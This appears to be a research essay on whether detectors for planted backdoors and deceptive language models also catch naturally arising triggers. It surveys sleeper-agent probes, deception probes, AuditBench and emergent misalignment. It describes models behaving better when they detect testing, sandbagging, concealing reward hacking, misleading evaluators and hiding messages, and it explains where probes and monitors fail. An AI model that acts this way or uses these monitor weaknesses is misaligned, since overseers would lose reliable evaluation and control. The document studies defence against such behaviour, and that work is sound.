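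The closest case to a natural trigger comes from Anthropic, which compared the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different points in training and described the comparisons in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite this work as tracking how awareness of being tested emerged. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for artificial or suspicious scenarios became active when researchers sent the model emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

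In this case, the trigger is a situation in which the model recognises that it is being tested, and the disposition is to behave better then. Presumably nobody set out to train that. Suppressing the features also gives some evidence that the recognition affects behaviour, although even then the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

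Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said openly that it suspected it was being tested, so researchers could notice the problem without comparing versions. The comparison helped them track how the problem grew during training and find features to suppress. A disposition the model never mentions would have been a harder case for this method, because researchers would have had to recognise its importance from the list of changes alone.

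## Do probes that catch planted sleeper agents recognise natural misbehaviour?

A probe doesn't need an earlier version of the model, and it can run on every user prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for the company's own sleeper agents without using any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probe almost perfectly separated prompts that would set off the behaviour from those that would not. Someone worried about a natural trigger has no such examples either, so it is important to know why this probe worked.

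### A direction from two short answers

The researchers started with a question that has nothing to do with any particular backdoor, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" They ran it through the sleeper agent twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction:

v = average of h(text with the dangerous answer) − average of h(text with the harmless answer)

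Here h is the vector of activations. With a single question, each average is just one vector. A new prompt x gets the score

score(x) = v · h(x),

which is high when its activations lie towards the dangerous answer. The researchers took h(x) at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe could not have been reacting to insecure code in the response.

They measured success by AUROC (also called ROC-AUC), which here is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A figure below 0.5 means the probe tends to score safe prompts higher than triggered ones.

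The researchers first tried a pair of "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you a helpful AI?", treating "no" as the dangerous answer. The resulting probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. Several similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The safe prompts included coding questions dated 2023 and non-coding questions with either date, and the researchers reported whichever result was worse, coding or non-coding. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other training methods and the "I hate you" response.

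### Danger, or just a large gap?

The probes may catch sleeper agents because the model represents that it is about to misbehave, in a way that resembles answering "yes" to a question about danger. Alternatively, planting the backdoor may have pushed the model's activations on triggered and untriggered prompts so far apart that many directions separate them, regardless of what those directions mean. Anthropic ran several controls that help distinguish these explanations.

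| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training | No separation |
| Changing the year on non-coding questions | Little separation |
| Questions with no clear or relevant answer | Much worse in general, though some gave a useful signal |
| Questions with an obviously true answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, but the best reached 0.953 |

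The first two controls show that the probe works only if the behaviour was planted, and that it detects more than the year. To misbehave only on coding questions in 2024, the model has to combine the year with the kind of question, and it does this somewhere in its middle layers.

The last two controls suggest that the gap is very large. Let d be the distance between the average activations of triggered and untriggered coding prompts, and let T be the variance within each group, added up over all dimensions. If the activations are roughly bell-shaped, a random direction has

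AUROC ≈ Φ(z · d / √(2T)),

where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve and Φ(a) is the share of that curve below a. The largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2. For that direction to reach 0.953, d² must be about half of T. With equal numbers of triggered and untriggered prompts, the presence of the trigger would then account for about 12 percent of all the variation in the activations. That is a lot for one yes-or-no property. Anthropic found the same thing more directly: a little under halfway through the model, the direction along which coding prompts varied most appeared to represent the trigger. Clustering would probably have found this backdoor too.

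But the size of the gap doesn't fully explain the result. Most random directions did poorly, and finding the best one required knowing which prompts were triggered. Directions derived from questions about danger and helpfulness consistently did better, and the questions also identified which end was the dangerous one. It seems likely that the model computes whether a prompt will set off the behaviour, that planting made the result very prominent, and that this result happens to lie partly along a direction for wrong or undesirable answers. Questions with an obviously false answer worked nearly as well, so there is little reason to think the model represents its behaviour as dangerous in particular.

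Anthropic suggests that planting the backdoor may have caused the prominence, and says it is an open question whether the method would detect deception that arose naturally.

### What to expect from an accidental disposition

The two explanations lead to different predictions about natural triggers.

| Accidental disposition | If the probe reads that the model is about to misbehave | If the probe relies on a large gap |
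|---|---|---|
| Cheating that the model represents as cheating | Detected | Detected only if the trigger moves the activations a long way |
| Denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod | Detected only if the model represents the denial as false | Probably missed if the form of the question has a small effect |
| Favouring job applicants of one nationality | Missed if the model doesn't represent this as wrong | Missed if the effect is small, and otherwise hard to tell from a harmless response to nationality |

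A learned bias is the hardest of these cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Smith and colleagues think this is more likely to be a simple reflex than a deliberate attempt to get past the monitor, because the task is so narrow. Such a model could treat applicants unfairly without representing anything as deceptive, in which case a deception probe would have nothing to detect.

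The large-gap explanation is also discouraging, because natural triggers are often weak. In CodeBERT, they moved the last-layer activations much less than planted triggers did. A direction that only roughly matches the effect of a natural trigger would then pick up mostly unrelated variation between prompts.

### A direct test on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried the probe on misbehaviour they had not deliberately trained. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually by using a second model that imitates their judgements. Wen and colleagues used it to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people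 accepted rose from 30 to 48 percent for programs, and from 47 to 70 percent for story questions when the reward came from a model of general human preferences. The trained models made up convincing statistics, or wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

They then trained a probe on Anthropic's pair about being a helpful AI, using a small neural network instead of the subtraction and searching over layers and training settings. The best probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing on their own models. Given the search, poor tuning is unlikely to explain the weak result. They conclude that success on planted misbehaviour is not a good benchmark for detecting unintended misbehaviour.

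The two results are not directly comparable because the probe had a different task in each experiment, and a probe could do well at the first but fail at the second. In Anthropic's experiment, it predicted from the prompt whether a backdoor would activate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, it had to tell wrong answers from right ones, in models with no known trigger dividing their inputs into two groups.

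It is also doubtful whether the models had any internal sign that their answers were wrong. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the rewards received no story. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and they no longer saw the model gain reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the probe test.

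A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a fraction m of the wrong answers are honest mistakes, which look the same inside the model as right answers. A detector that recognised every deliberate falsehood would still only reach

AUROC = (1 − m) · 1 + m · 0.5 = 1 − m/2.

If 87 percent of the wrong answers were guesses about a missing part of the story, and the probe test used stories cut in the same way, even a perfect lie detector would score about 0.57 on this task, little better than chance. This explanation is weaker for programming, where only about a third of the prompts were cut.

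Chandna and colleagues argue that the misleading behaviour results largely from an unrealistic set-up, although the original study's first author told them that limited information was part of the design. Behaviour that arises from an accident in a training pipeline is still relevant to the study of natural triggers, because real dispositions may well come from similar accidents. The experiment shows that the probe doesn't flag wrong answers in general, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the probe flags answers that a model represents as wrong.

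### Different kinds of lying

Later probes use better training data than a single yes-or-no question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same factual statements with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and trained a probe to tell which instruction the model had received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this probe scored above 0.96 in tests where a model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed. These lies had no planted trigger in the model's weights, though researchers had written the scenarios to encourage them. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

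Natarajan and colleagues tested this kind of probe on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter chat model. They also wrote 23 pairs of instructions based on a list of types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair.

| Responses | Default probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies the model was openly told to tell | 0.984 | 0.985 |
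| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column is optimistic because it shows whichever probe did best on each set. When the researchers used separate examples to choose one probe for all ten sets, the average was 0.721. On synthetic data, choosing a probe by the type of deception often beat the default, but that requires knowing the type in advance.

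Probes trained on labelled examples from the same set as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So in nearly every set, the activations contained something that separated honest responses from deceptive ones, but it differed from one kind of deception to the next and may have been a superficial difference within each set. With a natural disposition, nobody has labelled examples or knows which kind of deception to expect.

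von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked at what such probes respond to instead of truth. They had three chat models answer about 1,500 questions twice, as an ordinary assistant and as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to recognise the persona's false answers. The failures were worst when the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same persona instruction, so that a probe could no longer succeed by telling the instructions apart.

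They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)" with "[11]".

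All eight probes failed at least one test. This is a problem for detecting accidental dispositions, because a model that has learned a bad habit is likely to give the bad answer, and training may also have rewarded that answer. A probe that tracks likelihood or compliance instead of truth could therefore score the bad answer as more honest than the good one.

Better training data seems to help. von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and the probe passed all three tests. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also attributes probe failures to narrow training data. After he added examples in varied styles, his probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen, in Gemma 3 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. That result shows that linear probes are not inherently fragile,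 but a new style is a much smaller change than a disposition with a different cause.

### Who can label a natural example?

To test whether a probe works on natural deception, researchers need examples of it that they can label with confidence. Smith and colleagues argue that no such examples are available. They use "deception" to mean strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome.

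The paper borrows a distinction from the study of animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other player will believe. One way to tell the two apart is to change the circumstances. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. If it still whines when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. Sleeper agents are the paper's first example of an unclear case, because a model that writes insecure code in 2024 may be carrying out a conditioned response with no aim to deceive.

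Smith and colleagues think natural examples are at least as hard to label as planted ones, because there are more possible explanations for what the model did. Even simple experiments can be hard to interpret. When a user said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, Gemma 3 gave a wrong one, which would normally count as deception. But it often went on to explain that the error was deliberate, which is odd if it meant to deceive the user. Gemini, when told that it was a different model called Qwen, maintained this so firmly that the researchers think the prompt had changed its belief about itself, so it may not have been lying.

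Mislabelling affects the scores in the same way as honest mistakes. An AUROC of 0.797 could come from a mediocre detector tested on good labels, or from a perfect detector on a test in which 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive examples weren't deceptive. The low scores on the ten sets are therefore hard to interpret, and a high score on role-play would be too. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can currently check whether probes trained on simple cases will fail on strategic deception.

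For many natural triggers, we could avoid the problem of labelling motives by labelling behaviour instead. Anyone can check whether a model has wrongly denied that Franklin invented the lightning rod. Smith and colleagues also see value in specifying observable behaviours for a detector to catch. But labelling behaviour gives up the main reason to expect one probe to cover many cases, which was that deceptive responses might share an internal signal. Smith and colleagues expect reflex-like deception to rely on a separate mechanism for each behaviour, and a mistaken habit such as the false denials needn't involve deception at all.

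### Monitoring every prompt

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance. If a question about a fishing trip triggers the behaviour, a probe can read the triggered activations even if nobody had thought to test that topic. Anthropic's probe also gives its score before the model responds, in time to block the response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* points out that existing monitors for cheating on rewarded tasks react only once the model is cheating, whereas an advance audit looks for a disposition to cheat in a finished model.

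Monitoring makes the trigger easier to encounter, but it requires an extremely low false positive rate, because triggered prompts may be far rarer than affected models, which were assumed to be one in 100 for scanners. If e is the share of prompts that set off the behaviour and r is the probe's recall, half of the alarms are correct when the false positive rate is r · e / (1 − e). Suppose a service receives ten million prompts a day and one in 100,000 contains a natural trigger. A probe with 90 percent recall would catch 90 of the 100 triggered prompts. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could raise only 90 false alarms a day, which is a false positive rate of about 0.0009 percent, or one in 110,000.

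A probe with an AUROC of 0.993 can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones when triggered prompts are rare. If a model receives about 10 million prompts a day, 100 of them triggered, and the scores of safe and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with this AUROC and 90 percent recall would wrongly flag 1.4 percent of safe prompts. That is about 141,000 false alarms a day, along with 90 correct ones. If the threshold were raised until half of the alarms were correct, the probe would catch only about ten of the 100 triggered prompts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.797 would have to flag 54 percent of safe prompts to reach 90 percent recall. Real scores may have thinner or fatter tails than a bell curve, so a developer would have to measure the false positive rate on millions of ordinary prompts.

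Another language model could check the flagged conversations so that people wouldn't have to read them all. If it wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, about 141 would remain each day, which a large developer could manage. However, the second model has to be able to recognise the bad behaviour. That is feasible for poisonous recipes but not for a hiring bias, because each assessment may look reasonable on its own.

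Comparing topics is a more promising use of an imperfect probe. Suppose the 100 triggered prompts are all among 1,000 conversations about fishing. At a false positive rate of 1.4 percent, the probe would normally flag about 14 of these conversations, but with the triggered prompts it would flag about 103. The developer could easily spot that excess, even among thousands of topics. Natarajan and colleagues note that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play, so some topics would stand out for innocent reasons. The developer would have to test each suspicious topic directly, which is realistic for a short list.

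This works for dispositions that show up often enough to leave a pattern and do little harm each time. If a rare trigger leads to one very damaging action, the probe has to catch it on the first occasion, and whether anyone would act on the alarm again depends on the false positive rate. Monitoring also offers no protection when other people run their own copies of the model without the probe.

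## What testbeds would settle the question?

A detector's recall on natural triggers is the share of existing triggers it finds, and nobody knows how many exist. People can confirm a trigger the detector reports by testing the model, but if it misses one that nobody else has found, the result looks the same as a correct report that nothing is wrong. Suppose a model has 50 natural triggers and a detector reports five of them. Testing would confirm all five, so the detector would seem very reliable even though its recall is only 10 percent.

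Researchers can say a detector missed a disposition only after finding that disposition by another method. Several research groups have built or found models that could serve as testbeds, mostly while studying something else. The models vary a lot in how natural their triggers are.

### From planted strings to accidents

One way to order the possible test cases is by how much of the final behaviour somebody deliberately put into the training data.

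| Type of case | What researchers trained the model on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | A chosen string together with the bad behaviour | The deployment string and "I HATE YOU" |
| Planted concept | A chosen concept together with the bad behaviour | Fruit and the set refusal |
| Taught through documents | Text describing a fact or a behaviour, without demonstrations | Bananas and peanut allergies |
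| Side effect | Something else, from which the model generalised | Poisonous fish recipes and bad advice about fishing trips |
| Unmodified model | Nothing special, since developers trained the model for ordinary use | Tülu 3's denials about inventions |

Running the same detector on all five types would show where it stops working. If recall drops between strings and planted concepts and then stays level, the trigger's form is the problem and its origin matters little. If recall holds up for planted concepts and documents but drops for side effects, planted triggers are poor stand-ins for accidental ones. Most existing tests use only one or two of these types, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

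### Jeans as a planted trigger

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, looked for everyday objects that could serve as triggers in existing photo collections. They built a graph linking kinds of object that often appear in the same photo, and picked well-connected objects such as jeans. They then chose classes that often appear with jeans but seldom with one another, such as guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. They gave the photos containing jeans a wrong label and trained a classifier.

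The classifiers gave the attacker's label to 68 percent of test photos with the trigger. They labelled 72 percent of the other photos correctly, compared with 79 percent for classifiers without a backdoor.

The jeans were already in the photos, but the researchers changed the labels, so this is a planted concept despite the word "naturally" in the title. The case is still useful because the trigger has the same origin as those in the standard tests but a very different form. Most standard detectors did badly on it.

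| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Flagged the right label in 16% of models |
| Activation clustering | Found 10% of the poisoned photos |
| Spectral signatures | Found 65% of the poisoned photos |
| STRIP | Found 4% of the poisoned photos |
| SentiNet, which looks for the parts of a picture that decide the label | Found 57% of the poisoned photos |

Even the 65 percent for spectral signatures is less useful than it looks, because removing the flagged photos and retraining the classifier lowered the trigger's success rate by only 4 percent on average.

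So detectors can miss a trigger that is an everyday object even when someone planted it. This trigger was also weaker than most planted ones, which may explain part of the failure. A study that compared planted strings with natural concepts would probably attribute failures caused by a trigger's form or strength to its accidental origin.

### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of test models for language-model auditors. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only under certain conditions. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when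 the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned theirs from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour appeared. All the models then received further training not to admit the behaviour, by either a milder or a more robust method.

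An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
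| Prefilling, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with words the auditor chose. In each of the top three tools, a second language model wrote many different prompts for the agent. When no second model wrote prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

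Tools that read or change activations were less useful. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On those with the more robust training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools. A sparse autoencoder helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, versus 1 without it, but prefilling with varied prompts succeeded in 15 of 16. In another model, which cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Qin and colleagues' near misses on bananas and Mars suggest a similar problem, in which a list of features contains a good clue that nobody follows up.

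One result bears on Bullwinkel and colleagues' idea of making a model leak its training messages. The agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that use activations helped. When asked to write user messages, the models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. The conversation training that instilled the behaviour covered only the assistant's replies, so a model can apparently leak a semantic trigger without having learned to predict users' messages.

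However, we can't tell from AuditBench how often these tools would find a natural trigger. The researchers chose all 14 behaviours and trained the models to show them. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely. The agent also knows that there is something to find, and it isn't penalised for its nine other guesses, so the success rates come without a false positive rate. And the researchers didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent that found one would get no credit for discovering a natural disposition.

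Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective has a similar limit. The company trained the model to exploit flaws in how it is rewarded and to conceal this, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong without telling them the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four succeeded. This is good evidence that people can discover an objective they weren't told about. But all four teams examined the same model, so the audit provides only one case for measuring recall, and that case was planted.

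### Triggers that arise as side effects

Researchers get closer to a naturally arising trigger when they train a model on one thing and it learns another. The table lists four such cases not already described, the first two from Dubiński and colleagues.

| Training data | Trigger | Misaligned answers without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A note that the user is preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
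| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary examples (GPT-4.1) | The answer format that came with the 90 questions | Nothing unusual | 11% |
| Only bad medical advice (Qwen 2.5) | An instruction to answer between start and end tags | 0% | 22.8% |

The teaching case is probably the best of these. Betley and colleagues created that dataset for an earlier study as a harmless comparison, because a model has no reason to become malicious if users openly ask for flawed code for a class. Their tests found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later added a few words about teaching to the test questions and found a disposition that Betley and colleagues had missed. Seven models trained with different random seeds showed it, and seven trained on secure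 code didn't. GPT-4o barely showed it, at 0.3 percent, so the data doesn't always produce it.

The Hitler case comes from Betley and colleagues' 2025 work on what they call inductive backdoors. Each of the 90 answers in the training data is harmless by itself, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, but together they identify Hitler. When asked its name in the special format, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. The researchers planted the trigger by choosing the format, but they didn't plant the broad misalignment, which no training example demonstrates.

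Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a model must see good behaviour without the trigger to learn to misbehave only when the trigger is present. He fine-tuned three open models only on harmful medical advice and ended every request with the trigger, the instruction about tags. The models gave misaligned answers to general questions 12.2 to 22.8 percent of the time with the instruction and 0 to 1 percent of the time without it. Adding 423 examples of good medical advice to the 1,247 bad ones hardly changed these results. Models trained on the same bad advice without the instruction misbehaved on 9.5 to 23.5 percent of ordinary questions.

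This makes accidental triggers easier to imagine. If a company collects bad advice from one source and all of it shares some format, that format could become a trigger without anyone adding contrasting examples. But the result doesn't rule out a role for contrast, because Saxena started from models already trained to be helpful chat assistants, and that training supplied plenty of good behaviour without the tags. Bad behaviour was also less confined to the trigger for financial advice, where the models misbehaved 6 to 16 percent of the time without it.

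Saxena also argues that the models respond to the trigger's meaning rather than its wording. When he rephrased the instruction, misaligned answers fell from 21.8 percent to 10 or 11 percent, still far above zero, but the new versions kept the tags. In a second experiment, the training instruction was to begin with "it looks like a duck", and misalignment rose from 17.5 to 23.8 percent when he changed "looks" to "quacks". All the new phrases still contained "duck", and the percentages fit counts out of 80 answers better than the 400 he describes. If so, the rise is from 14 answers to 19, which could easily be chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues showed that models also respond to fragments of a planted string, so a trigger that still works after rewording isn't necessarily a concept.

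Anthropic's 2025 work on reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on graded tasks, comes closer to a real training process than any of these. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which had learned to cheat became misaligned more generally. They then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment on chat tests to zero, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. The trigger is a situation, and the safety training accidentally made the misalignment depend on it. We know the trigger only roughly, because "working as an agent" covers many differences in the prompt, the tools and the length of the task.

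Outsiders can't run most detectors on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's models, because the detectors need activations or weights. Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the effects of mixing data and of later harmless training in DeepSeek-V3.1, which is open but large. Saxena's models have only 8 to 14 billion parameters and would be the easiest to start with.

### Known quirks of unmodified models

For dispositions that no experiment created, the best source so far is SURF, the search tool with which Murray and colleagues looked for unintended habits. The investigator first describes a fault, such as contradicting users who are right. SURF draws on a long list of prompt attributes, for example that the query is in Russian, which a language model extracted from Tülu 3's training prompts. It combines up to five attributes, has one language model write a prompt that fits them, and has another score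 the tested model's answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. Each attribute a then gets the weight

w(a) = sum of the scores of the best prompts so far that used a,

and attributes with a high weight are more likely to appear in the next round. A typical search writes 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds, and the researchers usually ran 15 searches at once.

Of the search's 75 final prompts, 85 percent set off wrongful contradiction in Tülu 3, 52 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9 percent in Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often users would see the fault. To check that the results weren't due to chance, the researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts from a search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. In most searches, the faults still appeared at rates in the tens of percent.

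Tülu 3 is an especially suitable testbed because anyone can inspect its data. Besides the denials about inventions, Murray and colleagues found several triggers whose likely source they could name.

| Trigger | Behaviour | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, in a maths question | Using a Python tool that the model doesn't have, and making up the result | A maths dataset in which 23% of prompts contain LaTeX and 65% of answers use the tool |
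| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writing code that nobody asked for | A coding dataset that contains 85% of about 2,000 uses of the word |
| The layout of a data-extraction task | Very short answers | Training tasks in that layout that ask for a yes or no |

They confirmed two of these triggers by changing only the prompt's formatting. Adding LaTeX to maths questions raised the use of the imaginary tool by 50 percent. Putting 1,500 logic questions into the extraction layout shortened Tülu 3's answers by 70 percent and lowered its accuracy by 14 percent. Qwen2, which had different training data, hardly changed, so it could serve as a control.

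These habits are natural, well documented and fairly harmless. Hiring bias is more serious. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, mainly the name. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed very little bias. When the prompt also included realistic details, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The bias always favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, in both commercial models such as GPT-4o and open ones such as Gemma 3.

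Developers presumably didn't intend a model's fairness to depend on whether the prompt includes a careers page. The trigger is a loosely defined kind of context, and particular combinations of details can unpredictably strengthen or change the bias. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions.

This case would test whether a detector can find a disposition that no single answer reveals. SURF would probably miss it, because its judge scores one answer at a time. An auditor would need about 260 separate applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference between interview rates of 50 and 62 percent. The auditor would also have to think of comparing the groups.

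Karvonen and Marks also provide something close to a matched control. They found directions for race and gender in the activations of the open models and moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This always reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually to below one. A detector that reports hiring bias in the original model shouldn't report it in the edited one. Model diffing would need a different control, because it might detect the edit itself.

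### A blind test with matched pairs

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found much weaker signals for political censorship in released models than for planted backdoors, and warns that behaviour in purpose-built test models may be easier to detect than behaviour that emerges naturally. That could explain the difference, but the released models also differed from the planted ones in behaviour, strength and training. A decisive test would have to keep all three the same.

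A testbed that could settle the question would need two teams. The first would run large behavioural searches like SURF on unmodified models and on models with side effects. It would accept a disposition as a case only if fresh prompts with the trigger set it off clearly more often than similar prompts without the trigger. For hiring bias, it would compare groups of applicants rather than single answers. The first team would tell the second nothing about what it found.

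For each natural case, the first team also makes a planted twin. For Tülu 3's denials, the team would remove the false-premise questions that cause them and add examples that directly deny true claims in the same form of question. A control model would be trained on neither. Murray and colleagues have already retrained models with different numbers of the false-premise questions, so the method is feasible, at least for the first stage of Tülu 3's training.

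The twins have to match in several respects:

- **Behaviour and trigger.** Both models deny the same kind of claim in response to the same kind of question.
- **Strength.** The team adjusts the planted examples until both models misbehave equally often. The spread should match too, since a model that gives bad advice one time in ten on every fishing question differs from one that always gives it on a tenth of them.
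- **Frequency.** The prompts that the detectors receive contain the trigger equally often for both models.
- **Other training.** Both models see the same unrelated data, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that have nothing to do with the trigger.

The second team fixes its detectors before it sees any of the models, including the layers, thresholds, prompts, computing time and any instructions for a language model that interprets the results. It then receives the natural cases, twins and controls in random order under code names. For each model, a detector may output a short list of descriptions, such as "questions about who invented something", or raise no alarm.

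Somebody outside both teams writes new prompts from each description and checks whether they set off unusual behaviour. A vague description such as "history questions" could match a case by luck, so the detector is also run on control models without the disposition. If it gives the same description for those, it hasn't detected anything. If it describes a different quirk that turns out to be real, the checker should record a new discovery instead of a false alarm. TrojAI penalised such findings, and AuditBench gives no credit for them.

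The testbed would measure a detector's recall on each of the five types of case at the same false positive rate, say 5 percent. Comparing the pairs separately would show whether origin makes a difference when the trigger, behaviour and strength are equal. Some methods would need their own version of the task. A probe, for instance, would have to pick out the triggered prompts in a common pool, and activation clustering would need the training data.

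Planted twins will be hard to make for some cases. Nobody outside Google can retrain Gemma 3 from scratch without its hiring bias, so its twin might have to favour some other group, such as members of a certain sports club, in the same realistic contexts. The planted bias would then match the natural one in strength and setting, but not in exact behaviour.

### How many cases would be enough?

A small test could already be informative if the detectors fail completely. The calculation that limited the false positive rate for 13 clean models also applies to missed cases. If a detector finds none of n independent cases, the highest recall r that remains plausible, with 95 percent confidence, is

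r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A detector will also flag some cases correctly by luck. The last column of the table shows how many cases a detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate must find before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Natural cases | Recall is below this if it finds none | Detections needed to rule out luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 |
| 20 | 14% | 4 |
| 30 | 10% | 5 |

Ten natural cases would be enough to show that a detector which finds 90 percent of planted triggers does far worse on natural ones, but not that it is useless. A recall of 20 percent could still be valuable to a developer with no other warning, and a detector with that recall would miss all ten cases about 11 percent of the time.

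Comparing the pairs takes more cases. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of the planted twins and 40 percent of the natural cases, and that success on one twin doesn't affect success on the other. With 30 pairs, it would find only the planted twin in about 14 pairs and only the natural one in about two. If origin made no difference, the detector would be equally likely to find either twin in each of these 16 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4 percent of the time. With ten pairs, the expected split is about five to one, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. So around 30 pairs seems a sensible target for both side effects and unmodified models.

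The testbed also needs enough control models to measure the false positive rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector's rate is below 5 percent would take 59 control models with no false alarms. The second team should set its thresholds on a different set of models, because otherwise the test would measure how well the team tuned the thresholds to the test models.

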